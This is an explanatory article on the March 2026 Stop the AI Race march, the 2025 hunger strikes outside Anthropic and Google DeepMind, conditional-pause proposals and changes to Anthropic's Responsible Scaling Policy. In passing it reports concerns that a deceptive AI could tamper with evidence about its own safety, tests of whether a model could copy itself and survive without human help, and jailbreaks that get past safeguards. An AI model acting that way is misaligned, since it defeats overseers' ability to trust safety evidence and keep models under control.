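# The Stop the AI Race march in San Francisco, March 2026, and its demand for a conditional pause

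## The competition between AI labs and the calls to pause it

On Saturday 21 March 2026, about 200 people marched through San Francisco from Anthropic's office to OpenAI's and then xAI's. All three companies build some of the world's most capable artificial intelligence systems. The organisers, Stop The AI Race (2026), demanded only that every chief executive publicly commit to pausing frontier AI development if every other lab does the same. No company would have to stop first, a condition the organisers set because of how the companies compete.

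### Frontier models and the labs that train them

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest general capability yet reached. People in the field call the companies that train such models "labs", although they are large commercial businesses. The four that matter most here are Anthropic, led by Dario Amodei, which makes Claude; OpenAI, led by Sam Altman, which makes ChatGPT; Google DeepMind, led by Demis Hassabis, which makes Gemini; and Elon Musk's xAI, which makes Grok. They also compete with Chinese companies, which come up in nearly every argument about slowing down.

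A lab produces a model through a training run, in which thousands of specialised chips process text and other data for weeks or months and gradually adjust the model's internal numbers to improve its output. Engineers call the computing power this takes "compute" and measure it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. According to the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), most researchers accept the total computation in a training run as a good proxy for how powerful the model will be. Proposals for a pause therefore tend to target the largest runs rather than the AI products people already use.

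The marchers mainly feared the use of these models for AI research itself. Michaël Trazzi, who leads Stop the AI Race, told a local television station that AI able to automate AI research and improve itself endangers the human race (Campbell, 2026, *SF protesters call for AI pause at Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI*). This is usually called recursive self-improvement, which Scientific American explained as the point at which AI systems can "design and build their own successors with little human input".

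Amodei described how AI could speed up its own development at the World Economic Forum in Davos, in remarks that appear in A Letter a Day. A lab makes models that are good at coding and AI research, then uses them to produce the next generation of models. That generation arrives sooner and does the same work better, so the loop speeds up. Amodei said some of Anthropic's engineers had already stopped writing code and only edited what the model wrote. He was unsure how quickly the loop would close, because chip factories do not run faster when software improves and training runs still take time.

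Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary policy on managing catastrophic risk from its models, gives two reasons why faster AI research is dangerous in itself. First, if research accelerates enough, every other threat on the company's list, including biological weapons, could develop very quickly. Anthropic set its threshold at a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. Second, by that stage AI systems might be doing much of the research on which risk assessments depend, and a deceptive system could tamper with the evidence about its own safety.

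OpenAI also said in December 2025 that recursive self-improvement could be dangerous if researchers do not share information about it, according to Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026). Six months after the march, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the process was starting to happen across the industry and that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer. The labs already accepted that the danger was real, so the protesters' disagreement with them was over what a company that believes in the danger should do.

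### Why the labs say they cannot slow down alone

Anthropic set out the fullest argument against pausing alone less than a month before the march, in the version of its policy that took effect on 24 February 2026. The company reasoned that the level of catastrophic risk depends on what all developers do together. If one paused to build better safeguards while the rest carried on, it argued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced systems. The world could end up less safe. Economists call this a collective action problem because each party would prefer that everyone hold back, but none gains by holding back alone.

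In a post explaining the change, Anthropic (2026) added that no single company could provide some of the protections that very capable models might need. The research organisation RAND had judged that the highest grade of security for a model's weights (the numbers that make up the finished model, which a spy could copy) was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies.

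Amodei has also argued that Anthropic cannot slow down while "geopolitical adversaries" are developing the same technology about as fast, according to an early invitation to the march from Stop The AI Race (2026). Hassabis has voiced a similar concern on behalf of Google DeepMind. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* noted that both men suggested no single company could slow development without regulatory input.

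Altman and Musk have shown the same preference for moving together, at least in their reactions to others. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) reports that both responded favourably when Amodei proposed in September 2026 that the industry coordinate on a slower pace. Their responses do not amount to a stated reason for not slowing down alone, but they fit the same reasoning.

The argument has real force, but it is a forecast. Anthropic conceded that the situation it described "has not yet arisen", since no frontier lab had paused and then watched less careful rivals take over. The argument also assumes that the lab making it is more careful than its competitors, and not every lab that believes this about itself can be right. And it recommends what a company with investors would want to do anyway. Karpf made this point about Anthropic, which by September was preparing to sell shares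 to the public and, in his judgement, was winning the race. These weaknesses do not refute the claim that stopping alone would achieve little, but they make it hard for outsiders to tell a lab that would stop if it could from one that finds the race a convenient excuse.

### The open letter of March 2023

The idea of a joint halt was three years old by the time of the march. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on extreme risks from technology, published *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter to all AI labs. The letter called for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released that month. The pause was to be "public and verifiable, and include all key actors", and the letter asked governments to impose a moratorium if the labs could not arrange one quickly. During the pause, the labs and outside experts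 would write shared safety rules for independent auditors to enforce. Research on existing systems could continue.

More than 1,100 people had signed the letter when Kahn (2023) reported on it for Fortune, among them Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Emad Mostaque, who then ran the AI company Stability AI. The total later passed 30,000. The institute's staff wrote the text in consultation with experts including the prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. The text leaked before the planned launch, and pranksters added the names of people who had never signed.

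Altman complained that the letter lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed. Timnit Gebru, a researcher on the social harms of AI, thought it sensational and a distraction from damage that AI was already doing. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the danger of human extinction from AI, thought six months was far too short and wanted an indefinite halt. Amodei did not set down his objection until 2026, when he wrote that a pause "made little sense back then" because the labs would have had nothing useful to do with the time. He argued that the models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone effectively, so studying them for signs of dangerous behaviour would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. This argument is plausible for laboratory research but weaker against the other half of the letter's plan, because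 auditors, regulators and shared rules take years to set up, and that work can begin before a dangerous model exists.

No lab paused, and the Future of Life Institute wrote in its *Statement* (2026), issued in June of that year, that the letter "was not heeded". Musk told a technology conference in France in June 2023, "I didn't think anyone would actually agree to the pause," and said he had wanted to put his view on record (Fortune, 2023). He founded xAI that same year, and the marchers went to its office in 2026. Six months after the letter, Albergotti (2023) found in *Author of ‘pause AI’ letter reflects on its impact* that companies and consumers had only taken up AI faster. On the first anniversary, Aguirre (2024) wrote for the institute in *The Pause Letter* that the AI companies had, if anything, sped up, with vast new investments in training infrastructure. He took some comfort that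 governments had, in the same twelve months, produced an American executive order on AI, a declaration by 28 countries at a summit in Britain and the European Union's AI Act. But he concluded that safety would have to come from outside the companies.

The institute anticipated the 2026 demand in a remark in its 2023 answers to critics. Its staff suspected that the heads of the labs would like a pause but felt competitive pressure to keep going, and thought that a public commitment by all the labs would relieve that pressure. The letter addressed the labs as a group, and no particular executive had to answer it, whereas Stop the AI Race put its question to each chief executive by name.

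### Unilateral, conditional and capability-triggered pauses

Much of the confusion about what the labs have or have not promised comes from using one word, "pause", for different things.

A unilateral pause is a halt that one lab or country makes regardless of what the others do. For example, OpenAI would be pausing unilaterally if it stopped training its next model while Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI carried on. The labs say this kind of pause would be useless or even harmful.

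In a conditional pause, a lab halts frontier development only if the other major labs do too. At Davos in January 2026, Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked Hassabis whether he would advocate a pause if all the other big AI companies were willing to join. He replied, "I think so" (New Savanna, *Hassabis on the future of AI*, 2026). The marchers wanted the other chief executives to go further and make a firm public commitment.

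A capability-triggered pause begins when a model shows a specified dangerous ability, regardless of what rival labs do. The standard example is in the first version of Anthropic's policy, from September 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. For instance, a model that could help someone make a biological weapon would require stricter protection against misuse and theft, and without that protection Anthropic would have to stop working on it.

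These categories can overlap. Anthropic's old promise was capability-triggered, and it was also unilateral because the company made it regardless of what competitors did. Anthropic gave up the unilateral part in February 2026. An executive told TIME, in a remark Semafor repeated, that unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

The trigger had also caused trouble, because Anthropic had expected to be able to tell when a model crossed a threshold and often could not. In biology, its models passed most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high either. Better evidence, such as a long trial in a real laboratory, tended to arrive after a more powerful model had already come out. A conditional pause avoids this difficulty because nobody has to agree on how dangerous a model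 is before stopping, but the parties do need a way to tell whether their rivals have stopped.

Stop the AI Race cited the February change in its case for marching and wrote that Anthropic had "quietly dropped" its commitment. "Quietly" is a little unfair, because Anthropic published a long explanation the same day, though it does not use the word "pause".

### Michaël Trazzi and the groups around the march

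Trazzi is a former AI safety researcher who turned to making documentaries. In May 2025 he released a half-hour film about SB-1047, a California AI safety bill that AI companies fought over in 2024. *Things I learned making the SB 1047 documentary* describes how it was made. In September 2025 he fasted outside Google DeepMind's London office, in one of the two hunger strikes that led to the march. He has since led the Stop the AI Race campaign, and his method has stayed much the same. He goes to a lab's office with a question that its chief executive can answer in public.

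Several other organisations belong to the same loose movement, and their aims differ more than a shared march might suggest.

- PauseAI, which the software entrepreneur Joep Meindertsma founded in the Netherlands in May 2023, wants to halt frontier development worldwide until people know how to do it safely and under democratic control.
- StopAI is a San Francisco Bay Area group that favours a permanent ban and uses non-violent civil disobedience, such as blocking the entrances to OpenAI's offices.
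- QuitGPT is a consumer boycott that urges people to cancel their ChatGPT subscriptions.
- Evitable is a nonprofit that the AI researcher David Krueger set up to organise the public against the race to build superhuman AI.
- The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in Berkeley, is the oldest of them. Yudkowsky co-founded it in 2000, under another name, to speed up the development of AI. It turned to the risks some years later, and under its president, Nate Soares, it now argues for an international halt.

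PauseAI sees the race almost exactly as the labs do. The group wrote in its *Theory of Change* that because of competition between companies and between countries, "we should not expect a local pause". It proposes a pause through an international treaty between governments, or else through the supply chain. Nvidia designs nearly all the chips that labs use for training, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes them with machines from the Dutch company ASML. PauseAI argues that if any one of the three stopped, the whole industry would have to stop. Stop the AI Race agrees with this view of the competition but appeals to the chief executives first. Trazzi has since named China among those who would also have to stop.

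## The hunger strikes outside Anthropic and Google DeepMind, September 2025

The marchers' demand goes back to September 2025, when Trazzi put it to Hassabis during a hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's London office. Trazzi was striking in support of Guido Reichstadter, an activist who had begun his own hunger strike four days earlier outside Anthropic in San Francisco. Both men feared human extinction, and their public statements shared some wording, but they made different demands, and the 2026 march took up only Trazzi's.

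### Reichstadter's earlier protests

Reichstadter was 45, according to several reporters who met him that month. He had owned a jewellery business in Florida, and he told Zhou (2025), in *Man Goes on Hunger Strike in San Francisco Calling for Stop to AI Development*, that he had put a 20-year career on hold to warn people about advanced AI. In April 2022 he had already fasted for about two weeks over climate change, outside the offices of the mayor of Miami-Dade County. Two months later he spent 28 hours on top of a bridge in Washington, D.C., to protest the Supreme Court decision that overturned Roe v. Wade. Morgan (2026), in *Inside the AI resistance*, reports that he first worried about very powerful AI as a college student and that the release of ChatGPT made the fear concrete.

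Reichstadter came to AI activism through PauseAI, which requires its members to obey the law. He and another member, Sam Kirchner, wanted to break the law peacefully and in public. Holly Elmore, who leads the separate organisation PauseAI US, told Goldman, "I kicked them out" (*Pause AI and Stop AI*, 2026). The two men founded StopAI in 2024 and concentrated their protests on OpenAI.

Police arrested Reichstadter for chaining the doors of OpenAI's San Francisco offices. He expected to stand trial in September 2025, the month of his fast, but Morgan found him still awaiting trial the following February on charges from protests at OpenAI's headquarters a year earlier. StopAI welcomed a trial because a jury of ordinary people would have to consider whether AI threatened humanity with extinction. In November 2025, someone working for the defence served Altman with a subpoena on stage at a San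 Francisco theatre. Goldman reports that officers booked Reichstadter into the county jail the following month for allegedly violating a judge's order to stay away from OpenAI's premises.

Reichstadter went to Anthropic on his own, though some coverage presented the hunger strike as a StopAI action. By Morgan's account, he had left the group in August 2025 amid internal disputes. StopAI later said it had removed him that year.

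### Thirty days outside Anthropic

On 1 September, Reichstadter put a folding chair and a chalkboard near the entrance to Anthropic's building at 500 Howard Street and began a hunger strike, taking only water, electrolytes and vitamins.

Reichstadter also delivered a letter for Amodei. He told Zhou he did this on 2 September, but two other reports put it on the first day of the fast. One of them, The San Francisco Standard's *Hunger strikers in SF and London are calling for an end to AI*, adds that he left the letter with the security guard in the lobby, so Amodei may never have read it. The letter asked Amodei to stop developing the technology and to do everything in his power to stop the global race. If Amodei would not, Reichstadter wanted to meet him and hear why Amodei believed he had the right to put society in danger.

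The request for a meeting gave Anthropic a much easier way to end the protest than halting its work. On the ninth day Reichstadter told Wilkins, in *Anti-AGI Protester Now on Day Nine of Hunger Strike*: "My goal is to either stop work, or receive an explanation." He got neither, and ended the fast after 30 days. Morgan gives no medical or tactical reason for the date. In his closing statement Reichstadter criticized the companies and accused "corrupt and inept governments" of protecting a conspiracy against the human race.

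### The fasts in London and India

Three more people began hunger strikes within about ten days of Reichstadter's. Trazzi and Denys Sheremet, a student from Amsterdam, sat outside Google DeepMind. Samuel Shadrach, a 24-year-old engineering graduate from Bengaluru, broadcast his strike on YouTube because he lacked the visa and money to fast outside a lab.

| Striker | Place | Began | Consumed | Ended |
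|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guido Reichstadter | Anthropic, San Francisco | 1 September | Water, electrolytes, vitamins | After 30 days |
| Michaël Trazzi | Google DeepMind, London | 5 September | No food | 11 September, on doctors' advice |
| Denys Sheremet | Google DeepMind, London | About 7 September | Water, electrolytes | 23 September, after 16 days |
| Samuel Shadrach | India, by livestream | About 11 September | Water, electrolytes, magnesium | Planned for at least 18 days |

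Trazzi was 29. He had studied computer science and AI in Paris and worked on AI safety at the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre in Oxford that closed in 2024. He said he was there to support Reichstadter, but Reichstadter told Wilkins that the two had not coordinated their protests beforehand.

In a comment on *Hunger strike in front of Anthropic by one guy concerned*, a LessWrong post that reproduced Reichstadter's statement, Trazzi explained why Anthropic might be a better target than a more reckless company. He argued that many of its employees cared about safety, so a hunger strike at the entrance would start arguments inside the company. He also argued that Amodei had spoken openly about the dangers of AI and would look inconsistent if Anthropic treated the protester badly. Trazzi thought Reichstadter was more likely to get a meeting there than at OpenAI. He expected strikes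 at other labs to follow, and hours later he began one himself.

His own fast was short. On Thursday 11 September he announced on X that he had fainted and that two doctors had recommended he stop. Sheremet, who had said at the outset that he would stay for one to three weeks unless Google acted, carried on and finished within that range.

Trazzi fasted for about a week, though some accounts mention an 18-day strike at DeepMind. ThePrint's *An IIT & Berkeley graduate is fasting to stop AI takeover* dates his start to 5 September and Sheremet's finish to the 23rd, 18 days later. The 18-day figure therefore fits the protest the two men kept up between them outside the building, rather than either man's fast.

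Shadrach began his strike around 11 September, an estimate based on ThePrint's report that he was on day 13 when Reichstadter was on day 23. At the time of that report, he was still fasting and complaining of nutrient deficiencies. In his post *Day 8 hunger strike protest against superintelligent AI*, he ruled out fasting to death unless superintelligence (AI that outperforms people at everything) was more likely than not to arrive within a year.

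### Stopping at once or stopping together

Reichstadter called on Anthropic's management, directors and employees to "immediately stop their reckless actions", repair the harm they had done and make the public aware of the danger. He was asking for a unilateral pause, since none of these demands depended on what OpenAI or Google did. But he did not expect it to be enough for one company to stop. He told The San Francisco Standard that Anthropic should also use its resources to end the global race through international negotiations, and he told Zhou that the world's superpowers should agree to prohibit advanced AI.

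Trazzi modeled his statement on Reichstadter's. The text, which Remmelt (2025) reposted in *Hunger strike #2, this time in front of DeepMind*, repeats almost word for word the call to "do everything in their power to stop the race". Trazzi left out the demand to stop immediately and added a sentence asking Hassabis to state publicly that DeepMind would "halt the development of frontier AI models" if all the other major AI companies agreed to do so. Sheremet made the same request in the same words.

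Trazzi's proposal addresses the labs' main objection to pausing, because no lab would have to stop alone. He told Business Insider, in *The threat of 'superhuman' AI has sparked hunger strikes outside the offices* (2025), that if enough leaders made the statement publicly, "then you get global coordination around a pause". He hoped each declaration would make the next one easier.

He was less consistent about what the labs should stop. In his written statement he referred to developing frontier models, but in that interview he asked Hassabis to promise not to release any more of them. He repeated the request about releases in a first-person essay, *I'm on a hunger strike outside DeepMind's office in London* (2025). He wrote there that he feared recursive self-improvement, which he thought would more likely than not come before 2030. He did not think existing models could directly cause a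 catastrophe. A lab could reach recursive self-improvement using models it never released, so a promise covering only releases would not prevent it. The marchers of 2026 asked for a pause in development.

Reporters often missed the difference between the two strikers' demands. The San Francisco Standard wrote that Trazzi, "like Reichstadter", wanted a halt if other companies also paused, though Reichstadter had set no such condition. Business Insider quoted Trazzi's condition in full but summarised both men as demanding that AI companies halt development. Anyone who read only that summary would have thought Trazzi wanted a unilateral pause, which he had deliberately avoided asking for.

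Shadrach had a different demand, that the United States and China sign a treaty pausing further AI research. This is close to PauseAI's position and was not directed at any particular chief executive.

### How the companies and their staff responded

Neither company publicly answered the strikers or immediately responded to Business Insider's request for comment. Trazzi had wrongly expected Anthropic to be more likely to agree to a meeting because of its reputation for caution.

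Individual employees may have been friendlier. During the protest, Trazzi wrote that people from Google, Google DeepMind, Meta and Sony had stopped to express support. According to another forum user's summary of his posts on X, Trazzi had spoken to two sympathetic DeepMind employees and to David Silver, one of the company's best-known researchers, who had seemed vaguely sympathetic. In January 2026, Trazzi again claimed that there was support inside DeepMind. These accounts all come from him, and sympathetic remarks to a hunger striker are weak evidence that anyone pressed Hassabis to make the commitment.

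Reichstadter had hoped for more from Anthropic's staff. In a video call with Sheremet that a San Francisco Standard reporter watched, he retold the biblical story in which Abraham bargains with God to spare Sodom if ten righteous people live there. "Let's see if there are 10 people of integrity at Anthropic," he said.

### Criticism from within the AI safety movement

Some of the harshest criticism came from people who shared the strikers' fears. A copy of *Hunger strike in front of Anthropic by one guy concerned* appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, where many people concerned about AI risk gather. One commenter there thought Reichstadter's fast was closer to "delusional self-harm" than to legitimate protest. The commenter argued that a hunger strike can work by coercing its target or by winning public attention, but that Anthropic plainly would not give in and the attention would come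 mostly from people who already agreed. The commenter also said others might copy Reichstadter to gain the same standing among their friends, and reported the post to the moderators so that fewer people would see it.

Another user replied that effective altruists dismissed such tactics too quickly. This user had reviewed research on large nonviolent protests and thought it about 90 per cent likely that they work, but was very unsure whether that evidence applied to a hunger strike by a few people.

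The forecast about coercion was right, but the one about attention was too pessimistic, since Business Insider, The Verge, The Telegraph and Sky News all covered the strikes. The coverage did not necessarily persuade people, and some only laughed. One X user quoted by ThePrint told the strikers to hold their breath and stamp their feet. Three people did imitate Reichstadter, and one of them fainted, but Trazzi had counted the spread of the protest as one of its benefits.

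A hunger strike is supposed to make its target fear responsibility for a death, and some critics questioned whether these strikes could do that. One told Trazzi in person before he began that DeepMind should ignore him if he was not willing to die, and that if he did die, the movement would lose someone who could have done more good alive. A reader of *Day 8 hunger strike protest against superintelligent AI* asked Shadrach why anyone in power should react to a man who had promised not to starve himself to death. Shadrach replied that he was trying to reach the general public as well as the labs. Another reader called the fast "a costly signal", meaning that people are more inclined to believe a warning from someone who suffers for it. This is a reasonable account of what the fasts could do, but it makes them a form of publicity, and the strikers would still have to explain to the public why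 they were frightened enough to stop eating.

Mikhail Samin, another sceptic, pressed that last point in an online exchange with Trazzi. He respected the strikers' courage but thought the fasts would not work and might marginalise their views further. He also accused them of "vibe-protesting", by which he meant acting because it felt right, without a plausible route to success. Trazzi answered that the criticism applied more to Reichstadter than to the protest in London, and Samin agreed. Trazzi argued that Hassabis could reasonably grant his own request, given what Hassabis had already said about AI safety. He added that he was watching his health and that medics nearby were ready to help.

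Samin also thought it "vanishingly unlikely" that all the other major companies would agree to halt unless the American government told them to, so he expected that DeepMind's promise would never take effect. He suggested asking the labs to call on the government to stop everyone, perhaps on condition that China did the same. He accepted that a statement from Hassabis would be useful for showing where the company stood. A defender of the strike saw an advantage in the request because DeepMind could agree at almost no risk and the campaign would gain a public victory. Both sides expected the pledge to matter as a public signal long before it stopped any training run, but they disagreed about whether that signal was worth a hunger strike.

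Trazzi had offered to revisit the argument at the end of the year. On 8 January 2026 he released a 22-minute documentary about the London protest. In *The Hunger Strike To Stop The AI Race*, Trazzi (2026) called the film his best answer to Samin. He had predicted that the strike would do more good than harm, and he pointed to the press coverage and the support from DeepMind employees. The film cannot settle whether he was right, since he was one of the strikers, and Hassabis had still not made the statement when it came out.

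### From one chief executive to all of them

Later that month Hassabis gave his "I think so" answer at Davos. Stop The AI Race has since cited it on an event page, which describes a conditional pause as "the main ask of our Google DeepMind protest in September 2025". The organisers do not claim that the protest led to his answer.

The marchers put Trazzi's request to every chief executive. This followed from his original reasoning, since a promise that depends on the other companies does little until their leaders make it too. In September Trazzi had referred to "all the other major AI companies", but the marchers said "every other lab", which leaves open how small or distant a company could be and still hold up the pause.

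The campaign returned to Anthropic with a milder request. Reichstadter's letter had asked Amodei to stop at once and justify himself in person, but the march asked him only to say that he would stop if his competitors did. Reichstadter still joined the march, Futurism reported.

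## What the chief executives had said before the march

On its event page for the march, Stop The AI Race presented its demand as close to positions the labs already held. The organisers cited an answer by Hassabis and a remark by Amodei, both at Davos, and a clause in OpenAI's charter. They also accused Anthropic of quietly dropping a promise to pause and OpenAI of weakening its safety commitments. They cited nothing by Musk, though they planned to ask him the same question. Most of their claims are broadly right, but they leave out conditions that the executives and companies had attached, some of which are harder to meet than the one in the pledge.

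### Hassabis's "I think so"

Hassabis talked about slowing down AI twice at the World Economic Forum's annual meeting in January 2026, once in an interview with Emily Chang of Bloomberg and once on a panel with Amodei. Chang told him that some people wanted a pause so that regulation and society could catch up. She asked whether he would advocate one in a perfect world, where he knew that every other company and every country would also pause.

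Nonzero's *Which AI Titan should you root for?* quotes Hassabis's answer at length. After saying "I think so", he explained that he had always hoped researchers would work together as they approached artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as a system with all the cognitive abilities of a human being. He pictured an international institution like CERN, the European physics laboratory, where the world's best scientists would take the last steps carefully, with help from philosophers, social scientists and economists. But he said a pause by one company, one nation or even the whole West would be "no use unless the whole world agrees", at least on minimum standards, and added that "international cooperation is a little bit tricky at the moment".

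The organisers wrote that Hassabis had said he would "be open to a conditional pause", which is a fair summary, but his condition was stricter than theirs. The pledge takes effect when every other lab pauses, while Hassabis wanted countries to agree as well. He had a practical reason to include China, since he thought its technology was only months behind America's, according to Bloomberg's *Tech Chiefs at Davos Highlight AI's Power as a Geopolitical Tool* (2026). He also moved quickly from a pause to his CERN plan, in which scientists would still build AGI, but jointly and more slowly.

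Chang then asked what would happen if AGI arrived around 2030 and the rules were not ready. Hassabis hoped that enough of the leading companies would cooperate on safety and security, as he said Google DeepMind already did with Anthropic. He thought the companies might have to cooperate among themselves if governments could not reach an international agreement. That is closer to what the marchers wanted, but he was talking about safety protocols and did not suggest that the companies could arrange a pause this way.

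Nonzero reported that AI safety advocates applauded Hassabis's "I think so" online, and pointed out that it was easy to say because nobody expected all the other companies to be willing. That is true, but the answer was consistent with his other remarks. Semafor's *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress* reports that before Davos, while discussing the hardware shortages that were holding AI back, he said "it may be a good thing that it's not as fast". On the panel he argued that researchers could solve the technical safety problem if they had time and worked together, and that competing projects would make it much harder. He seems to have held this view sincerely, but he had not said what Google DeepMind would do about it.

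### Amodei and "figure something out"

According to the organisers, Amodei said at Davos that he would "figure something out" if he and Hassabis were the only ones in the race. They were almost certainly referring to a remark he made on the panel chaired by Zanny Minton Beddoes, the editor-in-chief of The Economist.

Amodei thought AI might be better than people at everything in one or two years, or a little longer, whereas Hassabis expected that to take five to ten. Hassabis said it might be good to go slightly slower than even he was predicting, "so that we can get this right societally", but that this would take coordination. Amodei said he preferred Hassabis's timeline. When he asked aloud a little later why the industry could not slow down to match it, Beddoes told him, "Well, you could just slow down."

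Amodei replied that he could not while geopolitical adversaries kept building the same technology, because an agreement with them would be very hard to enforce. His solution was for the United States to stop selling advanced chips to China. He said the competition would then be not between the two countries but "between me and Demis, which I'm very confident that we can work out", according to the World Economic Forum's transcript.

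The phrase "figure something out" does not occur in that transcript, which the Forum made with speech recognition software and warns may contain errors. Amodei also gave three interviews at Davos, according to eWeek's *Anthropic CEO*, so he may have used the phrase in one of them. It is a reasonable paraphrase of what he said on the panel, but the organisers put it in quotation marks.

More importantly, they also left out that Amodei was recommending a change in American chip export policy, and that he expected to reach an understanding with Hassabis only after the government had made it. He did not say that the understanding would be a pause, or explain how two companies could settle the matter while OpenAI and xAI carried on.

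Nonzero contrasted Hassabis, who has long wanted international cooperation on AI, with Amodei. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei wanted a coalition of democracies to restrict their rivals' access to key technologies and turn its lead in AI into a lasting advantage. A chip ban is attractive because it doesn't require trusting China to keep a promise. But a country that others are trying to shut out of the technology has little reason to join them in a voluntary pause, so Amodei's plan could make the marchers' condition harder to satisfy if the pledge has to cover Chinese labs.

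At the end of the panel, Beddoes suggested that everyone should hope AI took longer to arrive. One of the men answered, "I would prefer that. I think that would be better for the world." The Forum's transcript attributes this to Hassabis, while Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world's too busy to help* attributes it to Amodei. Both had already said much the same. Transformer compared their position to a prisoner's dilemma, a two-player collective action problem, and noted the bad timing. At the same meeting, the Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, had described a "rupture" in the international order, and the two executives were waiting for the kind of cooperation that he thought was breaking down.

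### What Anthropic had promised since 2023

Anthropic was the only one of the four companies known for a detailed promise to stop. The first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), from September 2023, sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely based on the biosafety levels that American laboratories use for dangerous germs. It placed Claude 2, Anthropic's model at the time, at ASL-2, the level for models that showed only early signs of dangerous abilities. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon, or if it succeeded at half of a set of tasks designed to test whether it could copy itself and survive without human help.

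Each level required its own protections. Before training an ASL-3 model, Anthropic had to secure the weights well enough that criminals and other non-state attackers were unlikely to steal them. Before it released one, experts had to try to misuse the model and find no risk of catastrophe. If its models improved faster than its protections, the company committed to "pause the scaling", delay new releases, or both. It used "scaling" to mean any broad increase in a model's capabilities, whether from more compute or better algorithms. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a response to a British government proposal, called this commitment "perhaps the most notable aspect" of the company's policy.

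In a footnote, Anthropic also rejected the argument that it could move a model to a lower safety level if competitors had released something equally dangerous, though it would later find this argument more persuasive. If other companies' models posed a catastrophic risk, it wrote, that "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to". Anthropic intended the rule to avoid a race to the bottom.

In version 2.0, from October 2024, Anthropic kept the central promise and described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk "below acceptable levels". In version 2.2, from May 2025, Anthropic wrote that if it could not show its ASL-3 protections were adequate, it would "restrict model deployment and further scaling". But the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who runs the policy, could approve quicker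 or simpler measures in the meantime if these gave the same level of assurance, such as blocking some of the model's answers or using a weaker model for certain subjects. The same two people decided whether the protections were adequate.

Anthropic also adjusted its own security standard in version 2.2. In May 2025, the month it first activated its ASL-3 protections, it changed the standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders, such as an employee with regular access to the weights. It reasoned that the main danger came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that this was more likely to happen through a jailbreak (a way around a model's safeguards) than through theft. That reasoning may well be sound, but the change didn't need approval from anyone outside the company. The 2023 promise was a real constraint, and Anthropic says it pushed the company to develop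 better safeguards sooner. But Anthropic's own account of the policy's first two and a half years doesn't show a case that tested whether the promise would stop a valuable training run.

### What version 3.0 removed

Until 24 February 2026, the policy required Anthropic to stop whenever its protections fell behind its models. Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The strictest protections are now industry recommendations, and the company wrote that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

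The difference between what Anthropic recommends for all developers and what it plans to do itself is clearest for models that could automate or greatly accelerate AI research. It recommends that any developer of such a model make a strong argument that even teams backed by a powerful state could not use or steal it to cause a catastrophe. Its own plans are for ambitious security research, complete logs of its internal AI development, systematic checks of Claude's behaviour and published reports on the results. These plans are substantial, but the company can carry out all of them, fail to reach the recommended standard and still continue training. It calls the goals in its safety roadmap "public goals" rather than hard commitments.

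The new policy also requires Anthropic to publish a Risk Report every three to six months explaining why the benefits of its models justify their risks. Anthropic may now argue that its models add little to dangers that other companies' models create anyway. If a decision to go ahead depends heavily on that argument, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must explicitly approve the report. The policy therefore lets rivals' behaviour influence Anthropic's decisions, which the 2023 footnote had tried to prevent, although the company has to make the argument in public.

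In the accompanying post, Anthropic gave a political reason for the change alongside the competitive and technical ones. It had hoped that when a model crossed a threshold, the evidence would persuade other companies and governments to act. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months of the first version, but the American government had turned towards competitiveness and growth, and safety had made little progress at the federal level. Anthropic also considered keeping the old structure and defining the higher safety levels so loosely that it could easily comply. To its credit, it rejected this option because it would "undermine the intended spirit of the RSP".

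Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, was blunter. He told TIME that the company felt it "wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models", Futurism reported. He also told the magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense with competitors "blazing ahead". Semafor quoted a board member who wrote that the new approach was more flexible than "tying [ourselves] to the mast". In the *Odyssey*, Odysseus has his crew bind him to the mast because he knows he will want to break free once he hears the Sirens. Critics of the change could argue that a promise to pause is likewise only worth making if it still holds when breaking it becomes tempting.

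But Kaplan's argument was only about stopping alone. His objection would not apply if competitors stopped too, so the marchers could accept his whole argument and still ask Amodei for the pledge.

### Whether Anthropic "quietly dropped" its promise

The word "dropped" is accurate. Semafor also used it, and TIME reported that Anthropic was abandoning the central pledge of its safety policy. But the organisers simplified the pledge when they described it as a promise to pause if Anthropic's AI "became too dangerous". The old policy allowed Anthropic to build a dangerous model as long as its protections were adequate for the danger.

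Anthropic officials told TIME about the policy change themselves and offered the company's chief science officer for an interview, so it is wrong to say that the company made the change "quietly." TIME published its exclusive on the day the new policy took effect, under a headline that Issuepedia's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge* (2026) preserves.

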